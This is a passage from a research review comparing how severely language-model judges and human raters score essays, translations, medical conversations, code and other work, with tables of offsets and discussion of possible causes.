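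Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but leave agreement with people about the same. This isn't very surprising, since weighted kappa falls as an offset grows. The exception was the change from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, where the average score dropped by 71 points but kappa showed no clear change. The comparisons used hosted services, so some of the shifts may come from the software that runs a model and not from the model itself.

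### Dialogues, answers and medical conversations

Essays are unusual because students write them to be graded. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on a wider range of work. Seven of their datasets used ordered rating scales. One contained essays by English learners, four contained dialogues or single turns from dialogues, one contained replies from AI assistants, and one contained long answers to questions.

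On six of the seven datasets, all three judges gave lower average ratings than people did. The gap was largest for the learners' essays, where 36% of people's ratings were a 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with at most 4.2% of any judge's. The judges' averages were still lower on those six datasets when Rao and Callison-Burch asked for more reasoning effort, had the judges apply all the criteria at once, or used more expensive models from the same companies. Cheap models or too little reasoning are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

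However, the human raters followed each dataset's original guidelines, while the judges got Rao and Callison-Burch's versions of the criteria. This difference could explain some of the gap.

Rounding also affects the comparison. To get one human label per rating, the researchers averaged the raters' scores and rounded halves up. On the learners' essays, 47% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding raised the human reference by about 0.23 of a level and made every judge look harsher by the same amount.

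In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent talks with a simulated patient and can book appointments or request prescriptions. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, grade each conversation from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the researchers average their scores. Eight clinicians graded 75 of the conversations without seeing the judges' scores.

The judges were harsher than clinicians on the criteria most closely tied to patient safety. Their offsets (judge minus clinician) were −0.95 for clinical safety, −0.67 for carrying out tasks such as bookings correctly, and −0.52 for triage, which covers whether the agent asked enough questions and recommended the right level of care. They were slightly more generous about whether the agent had dealt with the patient's request, at +0.22.

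The usual agreement figure doesn't show most of this. On clinical safety, the judges scored almost a full point too low on average, yet they were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% of conversations.

Before the study, the clinicians did three rounds of practice grading, and the researchers compared their scores with the judges' after each round. This practice could have brought the clinicians closer to the judges, so the remaining offset is notable. But the sample probably exaggerates it, because the researchers favoured conversations with extreme scores. Those were presumably the judges' scores, since the clinicians hadn't graded the conversations yet. Conversations that the judges had scored unusually low would then tend to get higher scores from anyone else. Serious safety failures are also rare for the better agents, so a sample that favours such failures could easily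 have a more negative offset than the full benchmark.

Vatanparvar and colleagues consider strict judges desirable here because they are more likely to flag a potential problem than to miss one. That is reasonable if a clinician reviews whatever the judges flag. Strictness is less reasonable for the benchmark's pass rates, which count any score of 3 or more as a pass. A conversation that clinicians would rate 3.5 would fail if the judges scored it 0.95 too low.

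### Harsh on one version, generous to the other

In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026), the same model judge scored either more harshly or more generously than a person, depending on what it was grading. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but the result is hard to read, with names like "param_1" for the function's inputs. Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite this raw code with descriptive names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human volunteer then rated the usefulness of 20 pairs of raw and rewritten functions from 1 to 5.

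| | Raw code | Rewritten code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |
| Offset (judge minus human) | −1.70 | +0.50 | |

The judge and the person both preferred the rewritten code in nearly every pair, but the judge's scores for the two versions were 2.8 times as far apart. The judge used more of the scale than the person did, which is the opposite of score compression. Averaging the two offsets gives −0.60, which would make the judge look moderately harsh and hide that it scored the rewritten code higher than the person did.

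The exact numbers are uncertain. The volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering, and someone who works with decompiled code might rate the raw version differently. When the volunteer rated four of the pairs again, the new ratings differed from the old ones by 0.94 points on average. The judge and the model that rewrote the code also come from the same developer, so the judge may have favored the rewritten versions. Still, the judge's gap was larger than the volunteer's in 17 of the 20 pairs, so a few odd ratings can't explain the difference.

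*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) found little sign that GPT-5-mini graded its own work generously. The model wrote 30 reports explaining statistics on racial disparities in sentencing, for use in California courts. The model and people with training in statistics then graded the reports from 0 to 1. The model's overall average was 0.71, compared with 0.76 from the human graders.

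That offset of −0.05 is small, but it combines quite different results. The judge's scores were 0.19 lower than the human scores on whether the reports explained the limitations of the data, and 0.12 lower on some of the criteria about sample size. They were 0.05 higher on the handling of p-values. The judge and human scores were both perfect for attributing the disparities to systemic causes rather than inherent criminality.

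### Lenient judges

Some judges seem to score generously unless they are told to be strict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B grade the explanations that four models had written for 400 sentiment-analysis decisions (labelling a text positive, neutral or negative). The judge used a five-level scale for each of nine criteria, such as fluency and factual accuracy. All four models averaged about 4.5 out of 5. Overton included one of them, Gemma 3, because it had done poorly on the sentiment task, but its average almost matched the best model's.

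Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be a harsh but fair critic. The averages fell by only 0.15 to 0.25 points. Relevance scores stayed at or just below 5.00, while coherence scores fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points for three of the models and from 4.86 to 3.63 for GPT-OSS-120B's own explanations. The original instructions had already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so asking once for strictness evidently doesn't guarantee it.

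This experiment shows that wording affects severity, but it can't show that the judge was too generous, because no person graded the explanations, which may have been good. Gemma 3's weak results don't show it either, since a model can explain a wrong label clearly.

Studies with human ratings provide firmer evidence of leniency. Apart from Llama 3.3's +30 points in Portuguese and Llama 2's scores on learners' essays, the clearest case is the Decider, a judge from Perplexity that Rao and Callison-Burch also tested. It is fine-tuned from the language model Qwen3.8-27B and returns a probability for each permitted rating, without an explanation. On average, it rated the assistants' replies, the long answers and one set of dialogue replies higher than people did, and three other sets of dialogue lower. Its training data included human ratings from the same source as the assistants' replies, which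 may have affected how severely it rated them.

Whether the Decider counts as harsh on the learners' essays depends on how the human averages are rounded. Its offset was −0.46 of a level with halves rounded up, −0.23 with the averages left unrounded, and almost exactly zero with halves rounded down.

Judges can also be lenient on only one aspect of the work. Mathew and colleagues describe a study by Seßler and colleagues in which GPT models' scores for German middle-school essays correlated well with teachers' scores but tended to overestimate the quality of the content. The medical judges were similarly lenient on completing the patient's request, with an offset of +0.22, though their negative offsets were much larger.

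Published studies probably give an incomplete picture of how often judges score work higher or lower than people do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that researchers commonly compare judges with experts using kappa, correlation and similar statistics. Many of the judges agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but those statistics don't show whether the judges scored higher or lower than the experts.

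Each offset below is the judge's score minus the human score, on a scale where higher means better. The sizes of the offsets aren't directly comparable because the scales, samples and human references differ.

| Study | Task and scale | Judge | Human reference | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Portuguese essays, 0–1,000 | 12 models | One set of marks per essay from practice websites | −189 to +30; 11 of 12 negative |
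| Sunkavalli | English essays, % of scale | 11 models | Two trained raters | −31% to −12% on average |
| Mathew and colleagues | English essays, three scales | Six GPT and Llama models | One or two raters per essay | Mostly negative on ASAP set 7; mostly positive for Llama 2 on learners' essays |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Essays, dialogues and answers, ordered levels | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Dataset ratings | All three negative on six of seven datasets |
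| Rao and Callison-Burch | Same | Decider | Same | Positive on three datasets, negative on three; near zero to −0.46 on learners' essays |
| Vatanparvar and colleagues | Medical conversations, 1–5 | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, averaged | Eight clinicians | −0.95 safety, −0.67 workflow, −0.52 triage, +0.22 task completion |
| Asjad | Decompiled code, 1–5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | One volunteer, 20 pairs | −1.70 raw code, +0.50 rewritten code |
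| Komarla | Statistical reports for courts, 0–1 | GPT-5-mini | Graders with statistics training | −0.05 overall; −0.19 to +0.05 by criterion |
| Overton | Explanations of sentiment labels, 1–5 | GPT-OSS-120B | None | Unknown |

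## Severity labels on individual errors

One way to separate severity from detection is to plant exactly one error in a piece of work, then ask people and language-model judges how good the work is.

### One planted error at a time

*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* used this design with short Chinese descriptions of photographs. Two native speakers wrote a correct description of each photo, then made four faulty versions, each by changing a single character. For a photo of a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis, the faulty versions changed the man to a woman or a boy, the shirt to a coat, or yellow to purple. Raters saw each faulty version with either the photo or the correct description, which made 64 items from eight photos.

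Twenty-five university students rated every item from 0 to 100, where a higher number means a better description and so a less severe error. GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao rated the same items. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, rated only the text items.

The researchers report the results as a regression whose baseline is an age error shown with the photo. The baseline rating is 52.8 for people and 45.8 for GPT-4o. Replacing the photo with text changes people's rating by −1.9 and GPT-4o's by +32.3, so the text ratings are 50.9 and 78.1. The severity offset (judge minus human, so a negative number means a harsher judge) therefore flips from −7 to +27 for the same errors. Adding up the other coefficients gives an average for each kind of error:

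| Error | People, photo | GPT-4o, photo | Doubao, photo | People, text | GPT-4o, text | Doubao, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 | 51 | 78 | 66 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 29 | 38 | 79 | 62 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 | 59 | 87 | 70 |
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 | 26 | 70 | 44 |

GPT-4o is harsher than people in only one of its eight averages, for age errors with the photo. That 7-point gap is weak evidence, because it is slightly less than two standard errors, as implied by the regression. Doubao gives firmer evidence that a model can be harsher than people with the photo but more lenient with text. With the photo, it rated age errors 14 points lower than people did and clothing-type errors 19 points lower. With text, it was more lenient than people on all four kinds of error.

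The difference in ratings may come from the prompts rather than the photo. For text items, the models were told to consider how close the description was in meaning to the correct one, while for photo items they were told only to judge overall quality. A description that differs from the correct one by a single character is usually close to it in meaning, so the text prompt alone could have raised the ratings.

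People rated colour errors 20 points lower than age errors with the photo and 12 points lower with text. GPT-4o rated the two kinds about the same in both formats, and so did the DeepSeek models with text. Adding the same number of points to every rating could not correct this mismatch. Adding 7 points to GPT-4o's photo ratings would bring its ratings of age errors level with people's, but it would also raise its ratings of colour errors from 15 points too generous to 22.

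People also differ in how they rank errors by severity. In a similar experiment in 2020, van Miltenburg and colleagues found that crowd workers considered colour errors the worst and age errors the mildest. The students considered gender errors the worst and clothing-type errors the mildest.

Correlation would again be a poor guide to these offsets, because the format with the higher correlation had a much larger offset. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.72 on the text items and 0.60 on the photo items, but its offset, averaged over the four kinds of error, was +35 with text and +6 with photos.

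Each item contains one planted error, so extra errors are unlikely to explain much of these differences. Missed errors could explain them, because raters didn't have to point to the error and would probably give a high rating if they overlooked it. Overlooking an error seems more likely with a photo than with two nearly identical sentences, so GPT-4o may have been lenient on colour errors in the photo items partly because it didn't notice them.

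### Major errors in translations

Translations usually contain several errors, which makes severity harder to isolate. In Popov and colleagues' study of English–Russian translation, three professional linguists independently marked the errors in each of 600 translations and rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as major. The researchers used two of the three sets of annotations as the human reference and scored the third set and 13 models against it. All the models received the same short instructions and two worked examples.

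The table leaves out trivial errors (level 1). Its last two columns show how many of the reference's major errors each grader found, and how many of those it rated only 1 or 2.

| Grader | Errors per translation | Major errors per translation | Share rated major | Reference major errors found | Of those, rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.96 | 6.12 | 51% | 61% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.65 | 1.68 | 30% | 59% | 12% |
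| Qwen-235B | 4.94 | 1.66 | 34% | 59% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.57 | 1.55 | 28% | 75% | 18% |
| Grok-4 | 7.03 | 1.36 | 19% | 71% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.02 | 1.10 | 22% | 67% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.39 | 1.09 | 25% | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.84 | 1.09 | 23% | 60% | 27% |
| **Third expert** | 5.28 | 1.01 | 19% | 65% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.67 | 0.93 | 16% | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.26 | 0.90 | 21% | 65% | 30% |
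| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.09 | 0.77 | 15% | 72% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.49 | 0.70 | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.96 | 0.66 | 17% | 62% | 23% |

Eight of the 13 models marked more major errors than the third expert, and five marked fewer. But this split depends on the choice of expert. The two reference sets contain 1.13 and 1.11 major errors per translation, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking marked. Compared with either set, five models marked more major errors and eight marked fewer.

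These counts also depend on both how many errors a judge marks and how severely it rates them. Grok-4 marked about a third more major errors than the third expert, but it marked more errors of every kind, and the share it rated major was the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked fewer errors overall but rated a larger share of them major.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is an extreme case: it marked six times as many major errors as the expert. Only about two of the twelve errors it marked per translation (17%) matched anything in the reference. Even if it had labelled both of those major, four of its six major errors would have no counterpart in the reference. Most of its apparent harshness therefore comes from marking things that the experts didn't mark at all.

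### Major errors that graders find but underrate

The last two columns of the table come closer to comparing severity on matched errors. Popov and colleagues measured recall on major errors in two ways. The looser measure counts a major error in the reference as found if the judge marked overlapping text at any severity. The stricter one also requires the judge to have rated the error at least 3, one level below major. The difference between the two is the share of major errors that the judge found but rated 1 or 2.

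For the third expert, a professional linguist, recall falls from 65.3% to 54.0%, because they rated about one in six of the major errors they found at 1 or 2, at least two levels below the major threshold. Recall falls from 74.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 72.2% to 56.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

This calculation starts from errors that one expert rated major, so regression to the mean will make any other grader look lenient. It therefore does not show that both people and models are too lenient. The comparison with the third expert is more informative. GPT-5.4, Grok-4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro underrated about as many of the major errors they found as that expert did. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking underrated clearly more, while Qwen-235B and the two DeepSeek models underrated fewer.

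The three models that underrated the fewest of the reference's major errors also marked the most major errors, as we would expect if they had a lower threshold for calling an error major. GPT-5.4 fits this pattern less well, since it marked 50% more major errors than the expert but underrated the reference's major errors just as often as the expert did.

To measure exaggeration, we would need to know how often each judge rated the reference's minor errors as major. The study's precision for major errors probably counts a match with any error in the reference, even a minor one, so a judge could rate every minor error it found as major without lowering its score. Popov and colleagues define this precision as the share of a judge's major errors that match a major error in the reference, but the published figures don't fit that definition. GPT-5.4 marked 1.55 major errors per translation, and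 its precision of 63.5% would mean that about 0.98 of them were correct. The reference contains about 1.12 major errors per translation, so GPT-5.4's recall would have to be at least 88%, but the reported figure is 74.7%.

### Fewer major errors but lower scores

A judge can also mark fewer major errors than people and still give much lower scores. Popov and colleagues' most elaborate judge merges the error reports of three models into one. On a separate set of 600 translations, it marked 0.78 major errors per translation, compared with 1.00 for a group of experts. Yet its average scores were 60.2 for accuracy and 59.7 for fluency, compared with the experts' 76.6 and 74.8. It marked more errors in total (8.09 per translation against 5.60), and nearly all of the extra ones must have been minor or trivial.

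The experts then read the judge's reports and revised their own annotations. They marked 7.04 errors per translation after revising, an increase of 1.44, but only 0.11 of that increase was in major errors. The scores they gave fell by 4.3 points for accuracy and 2.7 for fluency. The judge may have found real but small errors that the experts had missed, or its reports may have influenced the experts. The study can't separate these explanations because it measured only how much the experts changed their annotations.

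People and models do seem to disagree most about small errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared four models with human annotators on English–German and Chinese–English translations, using the F1 score for overlapping marks. When any overlap counted, F1 was 0.51 between people and 0.39 to 0.44 between models and people. They then required the two marks to have the same severity as well:

| Severity | Between people | Between models and people |
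|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

A model could score low on minor errors by missing them, by labeling them major, or by marking different minor errors from the ones people marked, so the low figures don't show that the models were harsh.

In *MQM-APE*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to remove unimportant errors from the lists of translation errors that eight open models produced. For each error it had marked, a model corrected the translation and then judged whether the correction improved it. If it didn't, the researchers dropped the error. Most of the dropped errors were minor, which suggests that the models had been marking details that made little difference. But the share of marked text that people had also marked rose by only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of errors still didn't match the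 mix that people marked.

### Error counts in hotel summaries

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied one-sentence hotel advertisements that a language model wrote from longer descriptions. Crowd workers and models marked any claim in an advertisement that was misleading, or that the description contradicted or didn't mention. Two groups of workers covered the same advertisements, which the researchers had divided by the length of the hotel's description.

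| Descriptions | First human group | Second human group | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 176 | 154 | 258 | 85 |
| Shorter | 144 | 161 | 298 | 93 |

GPT-4o marked about 1.5 to 2 times as many errors as people did, often for nonsensical reasons. It was especially prone to marking claims as contradicting the description. Gemma 3 marked far fewer errors than people did. o3-mini marked very few, but those it marked were accurate.

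The researchers also asked the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct advertisement. The models then reported more errors. By contrast, Overton's request for harsher grading moved scores in the intended direction, so a judge's response to this kind of instruction is hard to predict. It isn't clear what caused the increase in errors, because the researchers made both changes together. The example could have affected what the models looked for.

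The human reference in this study is weak. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention tests, one of which was an advertisement for a hotel in Dubai that promised views across the Hudson River. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. Experts from the hotel-search company trivago checked 60 of the errors the workers had marked and found that 32 were not errors.

GPT-4o therefore marked far more errors than people, who had already marked too many. Gemma 3's lower count could be closer to the true number than the human count, although Gemma 3 may also have missed real errors. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with each human group's about as much as the two groups' marks overlapped with each other (F1 of 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.28). The workers agreed so little that this is only weak evidence that GPT-4o marked errors well.

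None of these numbers measures severity, because the three labels describe kinds of error. A judge that marks twice as many false claims as a person does might still rate each one just as severely.

### Ratings of social bias and safety harm

Judges also rate the severity of problems other than ordinary mistakes, such as bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same question several times while changing the user's sex, race or religion. In one case, a company founder wanted an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for a male user but an equal split for a female one. GPT-5-mini then rated the bias in each set of answers from 1 (none) to 5 (strong).

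The researchers compared these ratings with those of 47 people, after removing 28 others who had failed an attention check or given nearly constant ratings. People's ratings covered a narrower range than the judge's. On average, they were higher where the judge rated bias low and lower where it rated bias high. In the decompiled-code study, the judge also used more of the scale than the human rater did.

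GPT-5-mini may not exaggerate strong bias, for two reasons. Staab and colleagues grouped the answers by the judge's rating, so regression to the mean could explain some of the difference. People also read short summaries instead of the full answers, and a summary can lose the differences in tone that make an answer seem biased. Only three of the 352 human ratings were for answers that the judge had rated 5, so there is almost no evidence about the most severe cases. Overall, people's ratings differed from the judge's about as much as they differed from one another's.

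In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement on safety harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated reasoning traces and final answers written by 15 models, including the two judges. The judges scored each text from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical) for severity on each of 20 principles, such as privacy and the prevention of physical harm. Three people rated 80 of the texts in the same way, producing 1,600 scores each.

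| Text and statistic | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces, exact matches | 81% | 85% |
| Final answers, exact matches | 84% | 87% |
| Reasoning traces, correlation | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Final answers, correlation | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Many of the exact matches were easy, because most of the 20 principles have nothing to do with any given text. If 1,300 of the 1,600 scores were obvious 1s, a judge could match people on 85% of the scores while agreeing on only 60 of the 300 that needed any thought. The real agreement was probably much better, because kappa for whether a score was at least 4 was above 0.7 between judges and people, but below 0.7 between people. But these statistics don't show the direction of the remaining disagreements, so the judges could still be somewhat harsher or more lenient than people on serious violations.

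### Which results compare the same errors

Only some of these results compare how severely the judge and people rated the same errors. The rest compare how many errors each marked, or combine severity and count.

| Result | Does it compare severity on the same errors? | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in image descriptions | Yes, but raters may have missed some | GPT-4o and Doubao harsher or more lenient, depending on the error and format |
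| Major errors per translation in Popov and colleagues' study | No, only counts | Eight models above the third expert, five below |
| Major errors found but rated 1 or 2, same study | Yes, but only for errors the reference rated major | Some models similar to the third expert, others more or less lenient |
| Overlap by severity in Almaghout and colleagues' study | Partly, since it combines detection and severity | Not shown |
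| Hotel summaries in Schmidtová and colleagues' study | No, only counts | GPT-4o above people, Gemma 3 and o3-mini below |
| Social bias in Staab and colleagues' study | Nearly, but people read summaries | Judge's ratings more spread out |
| Safety harm in *Chain of Risk* | Same texts and principles, but not individually marked errors | Not shown |

The claim that judges rate errors as more severe than people do therefore has much weaker support for individual errors than for whole pieces of work. The only results showing whether judges were harsher or more lenient than people on known errors come from the image descriptions, where GPT-4o was more lenient in seven of eight comparisons. The translation evidence lacks a figure for how often judges call an error major when experts called it minor. Popov and colleagues have published their expert annotations and prompts, so other researchers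 could calculate this by running the judges again.

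## Why judges and people differ

Any explanation of why some judges are harsher than people must also account for the lenient ones. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that some models scored essays significantly above the human graders and others below. Both Gemini models gave ninth-grade essays lower scores than people did, but not twelfth-grade essays. A constant bias toward low scores can't explain that difference alone, so the essays or the human graders must matter too.

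Six explanations concern the judge, and each predicts something different. A seventh possibility is that the people are too lenient.

### Longer lists of errors

The simplest explanation is that a judge marks more errors than a person does, so its penalties add up to a lower score even if it labels each error as a person would. If this were the only cause, the gap would disappear when we compared only the errors that both had marked, and it wouldn't appear when a judge gives a score without listing errors.

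Some translation judges fit this account. The combined judge in Popov and colleagues' study marked fewer major errors than the experts but many more small ones, and it gave scores about 15 points lower. The essay judges in Sunkavalli's audit don't fit it, because they listed no errors and still gave much lower scores than trained raters did.

A judge's overall impression could also affect every sub-score, so that one weakness counts several times. Poor grammar, for example, might also lower the mark for argument. Researchers in educational measurement call this halo. Sunkavalli found that asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved it. But when judges and trained raters scored the same English essays, there was no credible evidence that the judges showed more halo than the raters, so it probably doesn't explain why judges score lower.

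### Reading the rubric literally

A judge might find the same errors as people but apply the written criteria more strictly. People often discount a small fault in good work, as they seem to do with spelling mistakes in strong essays. If so, judges should rate the same errors as more severe than people do, especially where human graders rely on unwritten conventions. The gap should shrink, or even reverse, when people apply the rubric strictly too.

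Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied a university course in which students write proofs. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate one and a judge each graded the same 30 submissions to a five-part problem. The judge combined three copies of OpenAI's o3-mini, two that graded independently and one that picked the better result. When grading the quality of the solutions, the two assistants chose the same rubric level 87% of the time, while the judge matched the graduate assistant 67% of the time and the undergraduate 63%. On the last part, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the judge only 33%.

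When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The judge's disagreements with an assistant often came from giving a real mistake a lower rubric level than the assistant had. The judge also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's.

This is unusually direct evidence of a judge treating the same mistake as more severe than people do. But it comes from one model and one problem, and the researchers don't say how many disagreements had each cause.

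On high-school mathematics exams, the pattern is almost the opposite. *RealMath-Eval* examined 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from an expert's by at least two points. It attributed 26 of these disagreements to error severity. The judge often gave partial credit for work after a calculation error, while the expert applied the rubric and gave none. In another 20, the expert penalized a gap in the logic more heavily than the judge did. In the other 18, the judge misread answers with skipped steps or unusual formatting.

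The teaching assistants departed from their rubric in the students' favour, which made o3-mini look strict, while the exam experts enforced theirs, which made Gemini look lenient. Whether a judge looks strict or lenient may therefore depend as much on how closely the human graders follow the rubric as on how closely the judge does. Neither study varied the rubric or the graders, so this is an interpretation of existing disagreements, not a causal test.

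Experiments show that the wording of instructions affects how severely models grade. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested harsh grading personas on two computer-science exams. On the machine-learning exam, the added instructions made ten models less accurate and seven others more accurate. Those seven had been giving too many marks with a neutral prompt.

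### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Score compression could come from central tendency, the tendency to avoid the highest and lowest scores. The average offset would then depend on which work the judge grades. For example, a judge might give a 4 whenever people give a 5, give a 1 whenever people give a 0, and otherwise agree with them. Its average offset (judge minus human, where higher scores mean better work) would be −0.5 if people gave half the work a 5 and none a 0, and +0.5 if they gave half a 0 and none a 5.

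Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, looked for this habit in the scoring of a medical test in which the patient draws a clock showing 11:10. A rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The researchers took 597 drawings from a large US study of ageing, with 100 at each score except 0, which had 97. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored the drawings using a written description of all six levels.

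GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four. It came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings. But of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. The same pattern was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and it also appeared in a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. They added 30 scored drawings, five for each level, in case the model needed examples of what a 0 or a 5 looked like. Separately, they removed the medical language, in case it was leading the model to score cautiously.

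| Prompt | Mean absolute error | Correct on drawings scored 0 | Correct on drawings scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and only slightly at the bottom. A lack of examples therefore causes part of the problem, but medical caution doesn't seem to. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences taught the models to avoid extreme ratings, as people do. They didn't test this. A test would require comparing a model before and after such training.

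Regression to the mean could also push the scores toward the middle, because the researchers sorted the drawings by human score. To check for a further effect, we can compare GPT-5 with an image model that they trained on human-scored drawings and tested against the same labels. The image model made errors toward the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5's scores also rose less steeply with the human scores than the image model's did, though the difference in slope was only 0.049 and just reached statistical significance.

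Reluctance to give extreme scores explains GPT-5's low scores better than its high ones. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings that people had scored 0 and to only two that they had scored 1. It could evidently tell the two groups apart but set a very strict threshold for a 0. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4. GPT-5 seems to have had trouble telling a 4 from a 5, since a judge that was merely reluctant would still give most of its 5s to the best drawings. Zhang and colleagues instead take these scores as proof that the model can give a 5 and often withholds it.

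Language-model judges don't always cluster their scores near the middle of the scale, either. The judges of decompiled code and social bias used more of the scale than people did. Sunkavalli's check with a second rater confirmed score compression in only two of four essay sets.

### Not knowing what matters

A judge that lacks the relevant perception or expertise will be too harsh on some errors and too lenient on others. The offset could therefore be positive or negative, but either way the judge should be worse at telling severe errors from minor ones, and giving it more context should help. People treated colour errors as worse than age errors but GPT-4o did not, which fits this description.

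The clock experiment tests whether context changes a judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues removed the medical language and presented the task as a general assessment of image quality, keeping the same scoring scale. Removing this information about the test's purpose made GPT-5 harsher on the best drawings.

Unfamiliar work may cause similar problems. For *RealMath-Eval*, researchers had models write 224 solutions to the problems the students had answered, and the human scores came from the same expert grading process. All four judges were more accurate on the model-written solutions. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of them, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers. The students' errors were also more varied, and their next steps were harder for a small language model to predict. Rewriting the surface style didn't close the gap.

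These results are correlational, since the two sets of solutions differ in many ways. Software also transcribed the students' handwritten answers, which could have introduced mistakes, although the researchers corrected the transcripts. The main accuracy measures don't show whether the judges were too harsh or too lenient.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for features of an answer that go with disagreement. They assumed that every answer has an underlying human score, which they estimated from actual ratings, and that the judge's score differs from it in a regular way:

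judge's underlying score = β × human underlying score + γ × features of the answer

A negative γ means that when people like two answers equally, the judge rates the one with more of the feature lower. The researchers applied this analysis to six judges, using about 2,800 rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

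Every judge gave longer answers less credit than people did on both datasets, contrary to the common finding that judges favour length. The coefficients for length ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less credit than people did for creative, engaging writing, with coefficients from −0.32 to −1.27, and more for bold text.

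Maia Polo and colleagues call these associations, not causes. The judges may have failed to see why people liked an answer, or they may have just followed their instructions literally, since nobody had told them to value creativity. People may also be too impressed by length. We can learn little about average harshness from the coefficients, because the model has separate thresholds for people and judges, and those thresholds absorb any constant difference between the two.

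### Thinking for too long

A judge that writes a long reasoning trace before scoring has more chances to count doubtful faults as errors. If this causes harshness, scores should fall as the judge's own trace gets longer, and judges that don't reason first should score more like people do.

The available evidence mostly points the other way. Sunkavalli's essay judges had no room to reason and were still harsh. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had GPT-4.1 score the same answers from 1 to 10 under four sets of instructions:

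| | Score only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 8.46 | 8.71 |
| Strict instructions | 5.27 | 5.72 |

Reasoning raised the average slightly in both cases, while asking for strictness lowered it by about three points. But the reasoning traces were limited to 512 tokens, so the experiment does not show what happens when a judge reasons for pages, as some translation judges do. It also did not include human scores, so it cannot show which of the four averages is closest to people's.

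### Directions inside the model

In the main part of their July 2026 study, Xu and colleagues examine what happens inside a judge when an irrelevant detail changes its score. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If a bias corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, moving the activations along that direction should change the score, and moving them back should undo the change.

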